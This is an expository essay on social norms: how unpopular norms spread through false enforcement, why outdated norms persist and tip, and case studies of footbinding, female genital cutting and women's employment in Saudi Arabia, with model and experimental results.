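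In a witch hunt, the accused could save themselves by naming others, and frightened neighbours could show their loyalty by making accusations. Each new accusation gave more people a reason to do the same. Enforcement can spread this way without a metanorm that requires people to punish offenders, as long as enforcers look more sincere than people who merely obey.

To find out whether this motive could spread a norm that almost everyone opposes, Centola and colleagues built a computer model. It has 1,000 simulated people on a grid of 40 by 25 squares, with the edges joined so that everyone has eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always obey the norm. The rest are disbelievers. Everyone has a level of conviction, which is 1 for true believers and anywhere from just above 0 to 0.38 for disbelievers, with an average of 0.19. At the start, people all act on their own beliefs, and nobody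 enforces anything. They then take turns to make decisions under these rules:

- **Obeying the norm.** The pressure on a person is the share of her neighbours who are enforcing the norm, minus the share who are urging people to break it. A disbeliever obeys if the pressure is greater than her conviction.
- **Enforcing a norm one opposes.** A disbeliever who is obeying also enforces the norm if the pressure is greater than her conviction plus 0.125, which represents the cost of enforcing.
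- **Enforcing one's own belief.** A person who is acting on her belief multiplies her conviction by the share of her neighbours who are acting against that belief. If the result is greater than 0.125, she presses others to act as she does.

For example, a disbeliever with a conviction of 0.25 has eight neighbours, three of whom enforce the norm and none of whom oppose it. The pressure on her is 3/8, or 0.375. She obeys because this is more than 0.25, but she does not enforce the norm because that would require pressure greater than 0.375. If a fourth neighbour starts enforcing the norm, the pressure rises to 0.5 and she enforces it too.

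Since convictions are spread evenly, we can work out how many disbelievers would respond to each level of pressure.

| Neighbours enforcing the norm, out of 8 | Disbelievers who obey | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33% | 0% |
| **2** | 66% | 33% |
| **3** | 99% | 66% |
| **4** | 100% | 99% |

### How five people can convert a thousand to a norm

In one version of the model, everyone can observe everyone else, so five true believers make up about 0.5% of the people each disbeliever sees. Their pressure makes only the most timid obey, perhaps 13 people. The norm spreads no further because no disbeliever will enforce it unless at least 125 others already do.

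The norm also fails to take hold if people see only their eight neighbours and the five believers live far apart. A single believer can make some neighbours obey the norm but cannot make any of them enforce it, as the top row of the table shows.

But if the believers live next to one another, the norm almost always takes over. Suppose three of them live in a row. The disbelievers on each side of the row, beside the middle believer, have all three as neighbours, and two thirds of disbelievers in that position will enforce the norm. Once they do, the people beside the believers at the ends of the row also have three neighbours enforcing it, and enforcement spreads outwards in the same way. Some disbelievers may fight back, but someone with only three obedient neighbours does so only if her conviction is above one third, which is true of about one disbeliever in eight. Eventually the believers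 see only obedience around them and stop enforcing the norm, but the disbelievers keep it going.

Once everyone is enforcing the norm, one person urging others to break it would not undo it. Each of that person's neighbours would still have seven neighbours enforcing the norm and only one opposing it, so the pressure on them would fall from 1 to 0.75. Even the most sceptical disbeliever keeps enforcing the norm as long as the pressure is above 0.505.

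If everyone in the fully connected population were already enforcing the norm, nobody would stop either, but that population has no way to get from almost no enforcement to widespread enforcement. In the model by Helbing and colleagues, a minority's norm won only if most people were already following it. Here a minority of five can establish the norm without that initial majority, because they have to win over only their immediate neighbours, who then win over theirs.

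Adding an equal number of opponents with a conviction of 1 did not stop the norm from spreading. When people's decisions were partly random, the norm could even take over without any true believers, because a few wavering disbelievers sometimes happened to enforce it at the same time.

If nobody wants such a norm, abolishing it would be a Pareto improvement. But if five people want it and 995 do not, the norm could still be Pareto-efficient.

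### More believers, new converts and distant friends

Having more believers helps a norm spread only up to a point. In the fully connected population, believers start to win over the disbelievers once they make up about a third of the population, but beyond that their influence on the remaining disbelievers declines. This happens because true believers enforce the norm only if more than 12.5% of the people they see are breaking it. If 90% of the population are believers, at most 10% are breaking it, so nobody enforces it and the disbelievers do as they like.

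The result is similar when people see only their neighbours and the believers are scattered at random. As the number of believers grows, some end up close together by chance and start a cascade. But when there are very many, a disbeliever may live among believers who each see only one of their eight neighbours breaking the norm. That is 12.5%, which is not quite enough to make them act, so they leave her alone. If there were fewer believers, disbelievers anxious to look sincere would pressure her instead.

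Centola and colleagues sum this up by saying that five true believers can accomplish what 500 cannot. This depends on where the believers live as well as on how many there are. Five believers fail if they are scattered. Adding more believers to a cluster does not weaken it, because those on its edge still see disbelievers next door and keep pressuring them. So the comparison must be between five believers who live close together and 500 who do not.

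In another version of the simulation, disbelievers could gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing. In one run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by time 80. The norm suddenly collapsed at time 560, and by time 600 two thirds of the population were refusing to obey it. The people with the weakest convictions had converted first. Once they sincerely believed in the norm, they no longer had to enforce it to prove their sincerity, and they did not care enough about it to enforce it for its own sake. When they stopped enforcing it, the pressure on their neighbours fell, and the neighbours stopped too.

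This result depends on the assumption that converts keep their weak convictions, but real converts can be very zealous. If their convictions grew stronger after they converted, more of them would enforce the norm as soon as they saw people breaking it, and the collapse might not happen.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the ties between neighbours with ties to people elsewhere on the grid. Long-range ties help news and diseases spread, because one contact is enough to pass them on, but they hindered the spread of the norm. When fewer than 1% of the ties were replaced, the norm spread as well as before. Above 1%, it spread less often and less far, and above 10% it did not spread at all.

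This is because people need pressure from several neighbours before they will enforce the norm. On the regular grid, two people who live two squares apart in the same row share three neighbours. If everyone around the first person is enforcing the norm, the second is under pressure of 0.375, which is enough to make most disbelievers enforce it too. Once random ties have replaced some of the local ones, the two may share only one neighbour. The pressure is then 0.125, and the norm stops spreading. Wide mixing therefore protects people in this model from a norm that most of them don't want, whereas in the naming game it helped a group agree on a name, since nobody minded which name won.

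### What the model assumes

The model shows what would happen if people followed its rules, but it is not evidence that they do. Centola and colleagues write that they know of no study that clearly favours their account of influence over the alternatives.

One important assumption is that disbelievers are easy to sway. Even the most sceptical person obeys when half of her neighbours enforce the norm, while true believers never give in. This may be realistic for fashions in art or student drinking, but people often object much more strongly to norms that harm them or their children.

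The cost of enforcing also matters. If it were 0.375 instead of 0.125, three believers in a row could not make anyone else enforce the norm. John Bradford, who rebuilt the model in *Social Norms (Emperor's Dilemma)*, reports that the interesting results disappear when this cost varies. But his code differs from the original. It halves people's need to enforce their own beliefs, and it ignores neighbours who support a person's belief when calculating the pressure on her. His finding is a reason to check the original model at other costs, but does not show that the original results were wrong.

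Bradford also doubts the rule that true believers enforce most when almost everyone around them is breaking the norm. He thinks it more plausible that majorities pressure minorities. That seems right for many norms, since a lone believer who scolds a crowd may only get laughed at. But the rule matters less than it might seem to, because the believers only have to start the cascade. The disbelievers who continue it respond to growing pressure, as Bradford would expect.

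Centola and colleagues describe unpopular norms as a sampling problem, in which people see an unrepresentative few and so overestimate support for the norm. If so, people with only local ties should misjudge opinion the most. A 2003 study by Kitts of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, which they cite, suggests the opposite. Members did overestimate support for dietary rules that people upheld in public and broke in private. But close local ties made their beliefs more accurate, because people told their friends when they broke the rules. Neighbours in Centola and colleagues' model never confide in one another. If they did, a small community might be the easiest place to discover that the norm is unpopular.

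### Wine, vinegar and a nonsense essay

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether people enforce judgments they don't share. The researchers call this false enforcement. In their first study, 52 students tasted three non-alcoholic wines, A, B and C. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to C. The students believed they were taking part with five others through a computer, but the other five were simulated.

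Each student rated the wines after seeing the ratings of four others. All four had given A high marks and B very low ones, lower than their marks for the wine with vinegar in it. After the student had answered, the last taster dissented by giving A and B the same top mark. Everyone was then supposed to grade the others' skill as wine tasters. Half of the students were told their grades would be public, and the other half were told their grades would be anonymous.

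Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated B below A, 13 rated the two equally and 11 rated B higher. Students who had gone along with the group by rating B lower graded the dissenter below the four conformists when the grades were public, but above them when the grades were anonymous. The other students preferred the dissenter in both cases.

Eleven students thought B was better than an identical wine, so some of the 27 who thought it was worse were probably being honest. But honesty does not easily explain why this group criticised the dissenter only in public.

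The second study replaced the wine with a passage from an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately written as nonsense. The researchers told 76 students that a distinguished Harvard philosopher had written it. The 16 students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, between a C and a D. The other 60, who graded it publicly after seeing four people praise it, gave it an average of 2.73, or about a B minus. As in the wine study, students who had praised the passage rated a dissenter lower than the others when their ratings were public. When the ratings were private, they rated the dissenter and the others about equally.

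The third study tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. In it, 45 students read about a person who had praised an essay in a group discussion and then graded two other members of the group. Some read that he gave an 8 to the member who agreed with him and a 3 to the one who did not, and others that he gave both a 5. The students then guessed how he had rated the essay in an earlier, confidential questionnaire. On a ten-point scale, the average guess was 7.73 if he had punished the critic and 6.31 if he had not. The students' own opinion of the essay made no difference to their guesses, and even those who thought it was bad did not suspect him of pretending.

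These studies support the model's most surprising assumption, but the support is limited. In a pilot of the wine study, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, but the 18 participants still rated the clean wine higher. People may therefore need some doubt about their own judgment before they give in to mild pressure. Participants also lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and they all had to give grades anyway.

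The motive is also uncertain. Someone who has just praised an essay in public might mark down its critic to avoid looking inconsistent, without worrying about whether she seems sincere. Willer and colleagues acknowledge that more direct tests of the motive are needed.

### When enforcers arouse suspicion

If people sometimes enforce norms to hide their own doubts, others should learn to recognize when this is happening. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to China's Cultural Revolution, when people who loudly supported Mao often aroused suspicion. According to one memoir, Maoists compared members of a political body to radishes, red on the outside and white inside.

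They suspected it matters whether anyone has asked for the enforcer's opinion. More than a thousand Americans read online about six new students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. All but student 5 publicly opposed a ban. An administrator then announced that two of the six had privately favoured a ban, which meant one of the other five was hiding his view. In some versions, student 5 hinted that he knew who it was and might name him.

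In some versions of the story, the students had to evaluate one another's opinions, and student 6 either called student 5's opinion invalid or treated all the opinions as equally valid. In other versions, nobody asked for evaluations, and student 6 either spoke up against student 5 or said nothing. Readers judged how likely it was that student 6 had secretly favoured the ban, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

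| What student 6 did | Student 5 threatens exposure | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Criticised student 5 when asked** | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| **Treated all opinions equally when asked** | 6.74 | 6.32 |
| **Criticised student 5 without being asked** | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| **Said nothing, and nobody asked** | 4.77 | 5.47 |

When someone asked for his opinion, student 6 looked more sincere if he criticised the dissenter, as in the earlier study. But when he volunteered the criticism under threat of exposure, he looked less sincere than if he had kept quiet. He also scored much lower than the four other students who said nothing in that version of the story, whose average was 3.83. Without the threat, volunteering the criticism did not make him look less sincere.

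Some of the suspicion may have come from the interruption itself. In another test, a student who interrupted with an irrelevant remark about how much he was enjoying the session seemed even more suspicious than one who criticised the dissenter. But interrupting cannot be the whole explanation, because criticism without the threat aroused no extra suspicion.

This is a problem for the model, in which frightened disbelievers enforce the norm unprompted. If enforcing it makes them look guilty, they would do better to obey quietly, and the cascade would stall. However, the readers were judging an enforcer, not deciding whether to become one. People in a purge may misjudge how they look, or may think silence is more dangerous. In the Cultural Revolution, students kept accusing officials and one another even though accusers aroused suspicion.

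In the experiment, silence was also risky when someone had asked for an opinion. A student who then failed to criticise the dissenter got the highest suspicion scores. Unpopular norms should therefore be hardest to escape where people regularly have to say what they think of offenders, as at a denunciation meeting or in a group that asks each member for a view in turn. Reluctant followers have less reason to enforce a norm if they can stay silent without seeming to take sides, and the norm may then depend on the few who believe in it.

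## Do norms disappear when they stop being beneficial?

Some norms are unwelcome to most of their followers from the start, while others are useful until prices, tools or dangers change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri argued in 2016 that inefficiency is not enough to end a norm. This conflicts with what we would expect if people keep norms because of what they gain from them. People can carry on with corruption even when it has brought their society to the brink of collapse. An official who refuses bribes while his colleagues take them loses income and may make enemies, without making the country noticeably less corrupt.

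### Why people keep an outdated norm

Suppose that in the A/B game, two people who both chose A used to get only 2 each. Everyone was then better off choosing B, which always gives 3. An invention later raises the payoff when both choose A to 4 each, so the norm of choosing B is no longer efficient. But anyone who tries A alone still gets 0, and she does not find out about the higher payoff unless her partner tries A too.

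People might escape a bad norm if each knew that the others also wanted A, but they often misread one another's preferences, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, tested experimentally whether this keeps bad norms in place. If a bad norm lasts only because nobody gains by abandoning it on their own, it should survive even when people know what the others want. If it lasts because of pluralistic ignorance, uncertainty about others' preferences should be crucial. The results clearly supported pluralistic ignorance. Whether a bad norm persisted also depended on the strength of social interactions, as we would expect if people follow it to match one another.

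A rule can also come to seem right because people have followed it for a while. *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)* (Przepiorka, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2022) reports an experiment on this using the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if one person does a job that each would rather leave to someone else. The researchers tracked what participants did, what they thought people ought to do, what they believed others thought, and whether they approved of one another's behaviour. Conventions gained moral force even within a short laboratory session, and people kept to them after the incentives had changed. Conventions that treated everyone equally were especially resistant to change, and resistance was greatest when the change in incentives was fairly small.

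This resistance may have reasons other than fairness. Three housemates, for example, might each gain 5 when somebody takes out the rubbish and lose 3 by doing it. If they take turns, each averages a net gain of 4. Then one of them moves to a ground-floor room, and she loses only 1 by doing the job.

| | Ground-floor housemate | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They keep taking turns** | 4.67 | 4 | 12.67 |
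| **She always does it** | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The household as a whole would gain if she did the job every time, but she would lose, so she has a selfish reason to defend turn-taking. The others may find it hard to argue against a rule they have all called fair. Switching would be a Pareto improvement only if they compensated her, so turn-taking could last even if nobody is making a mistake.

### When circumstances change faster than behaviour

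In *Norm Dynamics*, Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023) use the term "mismatch" for norms that suited an earlier environment better than the present one. One of their examples is David Atkin's study of Indians who moved to another state. The migrants kept eating the foods of their home state, which were scarcer and more expensive where they now lived. Those most affected consumed 7% fewer calories than they would have with local tastes, in a country where malnutrition is a chronic problem.

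This may be partly a matter of taste, since a migrant who loves the food of her childhood may think it is worth the price. Distrust of medicine is a clearer case of mismatch. French colonial governments in Africa forced people to take part in medical campaigns, and the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan while looking for Osama bin Laden. People had good reason to be suspicious, but their suspicion outlasted the danger, and in Africa it has lowered vaccination rates.

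Such mismatches should be worst where people rely most on tradition. Giuliano and Nunn compared societies using climate records from the years 500 to 1900, and found that people valued tradition more where the climate had changed less from one generation to the next. The grandparents' way of farming is a good guide if the grandchildren face the same weather, but respect for tradition becomes a handicap if conditions change quickly. This happened to the Derung farmers who kept dividing their harvest by household after a tunnel brought paid work to their valley.

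Outsiders can also be wrong about whether a norm has lost its use. In 1979, an Asian Development Bank irrigation project forced Balinese farmers to give up planting practices tied to their religion. The developers did not know that these practices kept down pests, and the change did real damage. The farmers may not have been able to explain the benefit either, but they would still have lost it if they had dropped the practices for lack of an explanation.

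### Twenty people and two colours

In real societies, it is hard to know when a norm became harmful or how many people wanted to leave it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) controlled both. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, every student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue. In each later period, each student had some chance of starting to prefer green, and eventually everyone preferred it.

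When two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour. The first person to switch from blue therefore lost the most. The students knew how preferences would change, so if they got stuck, pluralistic ignorance could not be the main reason.

The tipping point in this game follows from three quantities. Let *b* be what a student gains by choosing the colour she prefers, *p* the largest possible penalty, and *q* the share of the others who choose green. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour, the calculation for a student who prefers green goes like this:

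1. If she chooses green, she meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then loses (1 − *q*)*p*. Her average loss is (1 − *q*)²*p*.
2. If she chooses blue, her average loss is *q*²*p*.
3. The difference is (1 − 2*q*)*p*. She gains by choosing green once *b* is larger than this, which means once *q* is above (1 − *b*/*p*)/2.

In the baseline version, *b* was about a seventh of *p*, so the tipping point was 43%. A student might switch before that point if she thought her example would make the general change happen sooner. To go first, she would have to believe that it would happen about six periods sooner, and the researchers estimated that only about one student in a hundred believed this. When *b* was two fifths of *p*, the tipping point was 30%, and she would only have to believe that the change would happen one and a half periods sooner. By the same estimates, more than half of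 the students would have believed that.

The researchers ran nine versions with six groups in each.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| **Larger benefit from green** | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| **Smaller penalty** | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| **Students set the penalty** | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| **Faster news of others' choices** | 43% | 1 of 6 |
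| **Smaller groups** | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| **Reward for leading** | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| **Information about preferences in other groups** | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| **Opinion poll** | 43% | 5 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, nearly everyone eventually preferred green, but no more than 20% ever chose it at the same time. The model predicted that groups would switch if the tipping point was below about 35% and would not switch if it was higher. This prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions.

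In the fourth version, the most discouraging one, students could have made change easy by setting low penalties, but they set high ones and raised them over time. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that students who still preferred blue first chose high penalties for anyone who deviated. Students who preferred green then did the same to avoid losses during a messy transition. Students were especially likely to raise the penalty after they had lost a lot from mismatches. So people may keep punishing those who break a norm that hardly anyone wants, because breaking it causes disorder.

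The poll and the information about other groups worked without changing anyone's payoffs, which helps reconcile the experiment with that of Smerdon and colleagues. The students could have worked out that most others had come to prefer green, but a poll let them all see it at the same moment, so each could expect the others to act on it. Faster news of others' choices reduced the number of attempts to start a change, since it is discouraging to learn quickly and accurately that most people are still choosing blue.

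Most of the people who started the change would also have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. So over the whole experiment, abandoning the bad norm was often not a Pareto improvement, although everyone was better off afterwards. The leaders tended to be people who took risks and disliked conformity. Rewarding people for leading produced leaders in all six groups, but in three of them too few others followed.

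Anticonformists, who always oppose the prevailing choice, may do more to help real societies abandon norms that are no longer beneficial than people who ignore social pressure and do what suits them. In the model in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, a population needs only about half as many anticonformists as people who ignore pressure to make the change. People who ignore pressure switch only when the old choice has become worse for them, which may be too late for others to follow in time, whereas anticonformists have already switched. But anticonformists are a nuisance while the norm is still good, so the benefit of having them depends on how often circumstances change.

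### How large does a determined minority have to be?

The leaders in the colour experiment suffered for their choices and could give up. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied what a minority can do if it never gives up. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30 and had them play a naming game like Centola and Baronchelli's, with random partners. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people working for them, who always entered a different name whatever their partners did.

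In five groups, this minority made up less than 25% of the group. On average, 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round, and those who tried it earlier went back to the old one. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

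The researchers' model explains why a few extra people in the minority can matter so much. Each player chooses the name that would have worked best with her last dozen or so partners. While all the other ordinary players still use the old name, she switches only if at least seven of those twelve belonged to the minority. The chance of this is about 0.07% if the minority is 15% of the group, 0.4% if it is 20%, and 1.4% if it is 25%. Each switch makes others more likely, but a player who switches soon meets people who use the old name and may return to it. Below the tipping point, players return to the old name faster than others switch to the new one. If players remember fewer partners, unusual runs of partners are more common, and a smaller minority is enough.

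The new name paid no better than the old one, so the experiment shows that people may abandon a convention that is still as beneficial as it ever was. But the people who persisted with the new name, unlike ordinary reformers, did not mind losing money. Ordinary reformers may also have to persuade people who are more attached to the old ways than anyone is to an arbitrary name for a face. Centola and colleagues expected such attachment to raise only slightly the share of committed people needed to change a convention, but they warned that 25% is not a universal figure.

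Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, cite other predictions of the tipping point, ranging from 3% to 40% of a population. They also point out that most tipping models concern conventions and leave out people's reasons for conforming, such as fear of punishment. A reformer who knows the tipping point but not why people conform would not know how to reach it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives the usual range as 20–30%, and stresses that the outcome depends on how clustered people's contacts are, how much they remember, and whether several neighbours reinforce the new behaviour.

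### The end of footbinding

Footbinding is a well-known case of a harmful norm that lasted for centuries and then vanished. China's Manchu rulers first tried to abolish it in 1665 (Ye and Zino, 2025, *Data-Informed Modeling of the Formation, Persistence, and Evolution of Social Norms*), but most women in the rural north still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. The practice then disappeared within about 30 years. In a group of families in the countryside south of Beijing, 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did (quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*).

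In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) used the marriage market to explain why footbinding lasted so long and then ended suddenly. Parents could dislike the practice, know that their neighbours disliked it too, and still bind their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry. A ban did not help, because future mothers-in-law would still look for brides with bound feet.

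Reformers got around this problem by starting associations whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first one safe because it gave members' daughters men to marry. If 200 families with similar numbers of sons and daughters joined, their children could marry one another, whatever the rest of China did. Members needed only a large enough marriage pool for their own children, not a quarter of the country or even of the county, much as people who want to play A can found a village of their own. Each new member made the pool larger and joining less risky.

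On this account, footbinding had long brought families no benefit except the one that came from everyone else doing it. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates disagree. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, they drew on interviews with 1,800 elderly women in three regions of China and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting still at work. Many village families depended on selling the thread, cloth and other goods that their daughters made by hand. When factories began to make such goods more cheaply, parents lost their reason to bind their daughters' feet.

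If Bossen and Gates are right, footbinding ended soon after it stopped being useful to the people who imposed it. That would support the instrumental theory, at least if we count the parents' interests and leave out the girls'. Quartz's *Chinese footbinding was about work, not sex* reports that Melissa Brown, who helped collect the interviews, also found that women married later in areas where binding was very common. She attributed this to families' need for their daughters' income. We would not expect later marriage if parents bound feet mainly to get their daughters married.

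The interviews don't rule out marriage as a motive for footbinding. One woman told Bossen and Gates that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her that nobody would want her with feet so big. When they got home, her mother made her sit down and spin. The mother may have wanted her daughter to marry, to produce thread, or both, but the daughter could only report what her mother said and made her do.

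We also can't tell from the speed of the change whether pledges or factories ended footbinding. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn note that a new behaviour often spreads slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, which can look like a tipping point even if no threshold was crossed. Factory cloth could have spread through northern China in this way, and footbinding could have declined as it did. To decide between the explanations, we would have to compare villages. If pledges ended footbinding, it should have stopped earlier where associations were active, even if girls there could still sell their thread. If factories ended it, it should have stopped wherever machine-made cloth arrived, with or without a pledge.

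Both explanations could be right. In the colour experiment, a group was more likely to switch when the benefit of switching was larger relative to the penalty for switching first. The collapse of hand-spinning would have raised the benefit of leaving a girl's feet unbound, and the pledge would have lowered the penalty in the marriage market. This could explain why the seventeenth-century bans failed, since girls' handwork was still valuable then and the bans did not provide husbands for daughters with unbound feet.

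### Does female genital cutting work the same way?

Mackie saw a parallel with female genital cutting, which is also tied to marriage in many places. According to UC San Diego Today's *It takes a village or 10*, he first heard of infibulation, one of its most severe forms, as a graduate student, and later argued that it could end as footbinding had. He thinks parents who cut their daughters do it out of love, because they want them to be able to marry.

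In the experiment in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, a player who kept to the existing norm got 100 points, while one who switched to the alternative alone got only 20. The group could change its norm only if enough players switched at the same time. In such a situation, persuading one family that female genital cutting is harmful does little good, because the family may agree and still be afraid to stop alone.

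In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had invented the same remedy as the Chinese reformers, a public pledge, without having read his article. Malicounda had pledged to give up female genital cutting, nearby villages deliberated and made their own pledges, and the idea was spreading. The villagers' independent choice of a pledge suggests that they saw the problem as Mackie did. It is weaker evidence that the pledge caused the change, because villages that agree to pledge have probably already begun to turn against cutting. Some families may also continue cutting in private after a public pledge.

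According to the coordination account, every family does best by doing what the others do. If so, either nearly all families in a community will cut their daughters or hardly any will. Charles Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Sudanese state of Gezira in *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (2015). They found that cutting rates varied widely across communities without any clear gap, and that families who cut lived alongside families who did not.

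This counts heavily against the simplest version of the coordination account, at least in that part of Sudan. A defender could reply that families coordinate only with those whose children might marry theirs, and that a village may contain several such circles. If half the families belong to a circle that cuts and half to one that doesn't, the village's cutting rate will be 50% even though every family follows its circle's norm. Testing this reply would require data on who marries whom. Even if the reply is right, mixed villages would be a problem for campaigns that assume each village decides as a whole.

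Intermediate rates also do not mean that families ignore one another. They may differ in how much they value cutting and still respond to what others do. This makes it important whom a campaign persuades. Imagine a village of 100 families, all of whom cut:

- 30 "easy" families would stop if at least 30% of the village had stopped.
- 30 "cautious" families would stop if at least 60% had.
- 40 "firm" families would not stop because of anything others did.

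A campaign has the resources to persuade 30 families directly.

| Families the campaign persuades | Share that ends up stopping |
|---|---|
| **The 30 easy families** | 30% |
| **The 30 cautious families** | 60% |
| **30 of the 40 firm families** | 90% |

If the campaign persuades the easy families, nobody follows them, because the only people who would stop once 30% had stopped have already done so. If it persuades 30 firm families, the easy ones follow, which brings the share to 60%, and then the cautious ones follow too. Firm families are harder to persuade, and a campaign might win only five of them with the effort that would win 30 easy ones. But a campaign that collects pledges from the most willing families and then waits for a tipping point may never reach one.

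Group identity can also keep a norm in place. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn report that tipping becomes much less likely when a new norm conflicts with people's identity. Outside pressure can strengthen that identity. After the First World War, some American states banned the teaching of German in schools, and German immigrants there became more likely to marry one another and to give their children German names. Families who see a campaign against cutting as an attack on their religion or ethnic group might cling to the practice for the same reason. Where most parents sincerely approve of cutting, there is no hidden majority against it to bring together, so a campaign first has to change parents' minds about the practice itself.

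### Telling people what others think

In Saudi Arabia, husbands have had much of the say over whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most young married men there supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many other men did, even in their own neighbourhoods. The researchers corrected this mistake for some of the men. Gelfand and colleagues report that months later, more women were working or looking for work.

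This is stronger evidence about real norms than the laboratory studies can give, since the men were making decisions about their own families. It also shows that pluralistic ignorance affected what men did as well as what they told interviewers, because learning that others approved would not have changed their decisions if fear of disapproval had made no difference to them.

The situation was unusually favourable, though. A couple can act without waiting for other couples, and if the neighbours disapprove, the wife can leave her job. By contrast, parents who decide not to have a daughter cut may not know for ten years or more whether they have spoiled her chances of marriage. The correction also helped only because the truth was encouraging. If a survey found that 80% of men opposed women working, publishing the result could make the other 20% more timid.

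Beliefs about others can change behaviour even when private values stay the same. In an early study of radio soap operas with messages about relations between groups, Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that listeners changed their view of what was normal, and some of their behaviour, but not their personal values. Broadcasters can therefore help end a norm that people privately reject, but they can also spread a harmful norm without first persuading anyone that it is right. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn describe how radio propaganda against the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 encouraged killing directly, and how each killing also made further killing seem more normal.

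### When does a lost benefit end a norm?

Followers can most easily drop a useless norm if each of them gains by dropping it alone. Spanish writers could spell the word for "only" as *solo* or *sólo*. Ye and Zino show that the accented form took over in the late nineteenth century and stayed dominant until the 2010s, when writers quickly went back to the plain one. They suggest that writers switched because the plain form was easier to type on American keyboards, though the Royal Spanish Academy had also advised in 2010 that the accent was unnecessary. The benefit of dropping the accent was tiny compared with the benefit of leaving a girl's feet unbound. But a writer who dropped it risked little more than mild disapproval, while a family that didn't bind its daughter's feet risked her future. Whether people leave a norm depends on how the benefit of leaving compares with the penalty for leaving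 early, so even a very harmful norm can persist.

When the penalty for breaking a norm is large, a norm that has stopped being beneficial usually ends only if something also changes many people's expectations at once, such as a pledge, a poll, a trusted survey or a shift in who is in the majority. *The marginal majority effect* reanalysed three experiments on political preferences, facts and tastes, and found that even a bare majority could substantially influence people's choices. If so, a fall in public support from 51% to 49% might do more to end a norm than a fall from 70% to 60%, because only the first changes which side people see as the majority.

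In simulations that Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn cite, populations whose members depended heavily on matching one another were slower to leave an old norm but changed faster once they reached the tipping point. An observer could easily mistake such a society for one content with its norms, since there is little open dissent until shortly before the change.

Some norms decay while they are still useful. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* reports an experiment in which seeing someone break a rule strongly increased rule-breaking, while seeing someone follow it had little effect. Examples had more influence when they came from someone socially close, and small violations sometimes led to larger ones. In simulations based on these results, even a minority who escalated could greatly reduce compliance in the whole group.

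This kind of decay threatens rules that people are tempted to break on their own. Many useful norms are of that kind, since they exist to stop people from benefiting at others' expense. Nobody is tempted in the same way to break a coordination norm that has become useless, because whoever breaks it first is worse off. A town may therefore keep an uncomfortable dress code for generations, because anyone who comes to church in sandals gets stared at. The same town may lose a sensible rule against littering within a few years, because dropping rubbish in the street saves a walk to the bin.

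## Do norms reduce conflict or produce it?

Even a norm that has outlived its purpose can spare people arguments. If everyone in a town knows what to wear to church, nobody has to negotiate about it. More useful norms settle in advance who yields, who owns something or who pays for damage. Under the whalers' rules, two crews usually knew which of them owned a whale, and the ranchers of Shasta County settled nearly all their disputes over stray cattle without going to court.

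Thibaut and Kelley's example of two people who repeatedly want different things shows how a norm can help by reducing conflict. For instance, a couple might go out every Saturday. Each gets a payoff of 4 from an evening of their own choice, 2 from an evening of the other's choice, and 0 from staying at home. If they argue every week, each wins half the time, and each argument lowers both their payoffs by 1.

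| Average per week | Him | Her |
|---|---|---|
| **They argue every time** | 2 | 2 |
| **They take turns** | 3 | 3 |
| **He always chooses** | 4 | 2 |

Taking turns makes both of them better off than arguing, but almost any rule would improve on arguing. If he always chooses, he gains 2 and she is no worse off, so even this one-sided rule is a Pareto improvement. A norm that prevents arguments may still be unfair, like the unequal norms for dividing land and harvests.

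In *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms*, Leeson and Coyne point out that economists mostly study people who already live under effective laws against theft, fraud and violence. Where no state enforces such laws, people need some other way to limit conflict, and norms are an obvious candidate.

A rule prevents a quarrel only if people agree on what the rule is. If one person thinks they take turns choosing and the other thinks whoever had the harder week should choose, they have one more thing to argue about.

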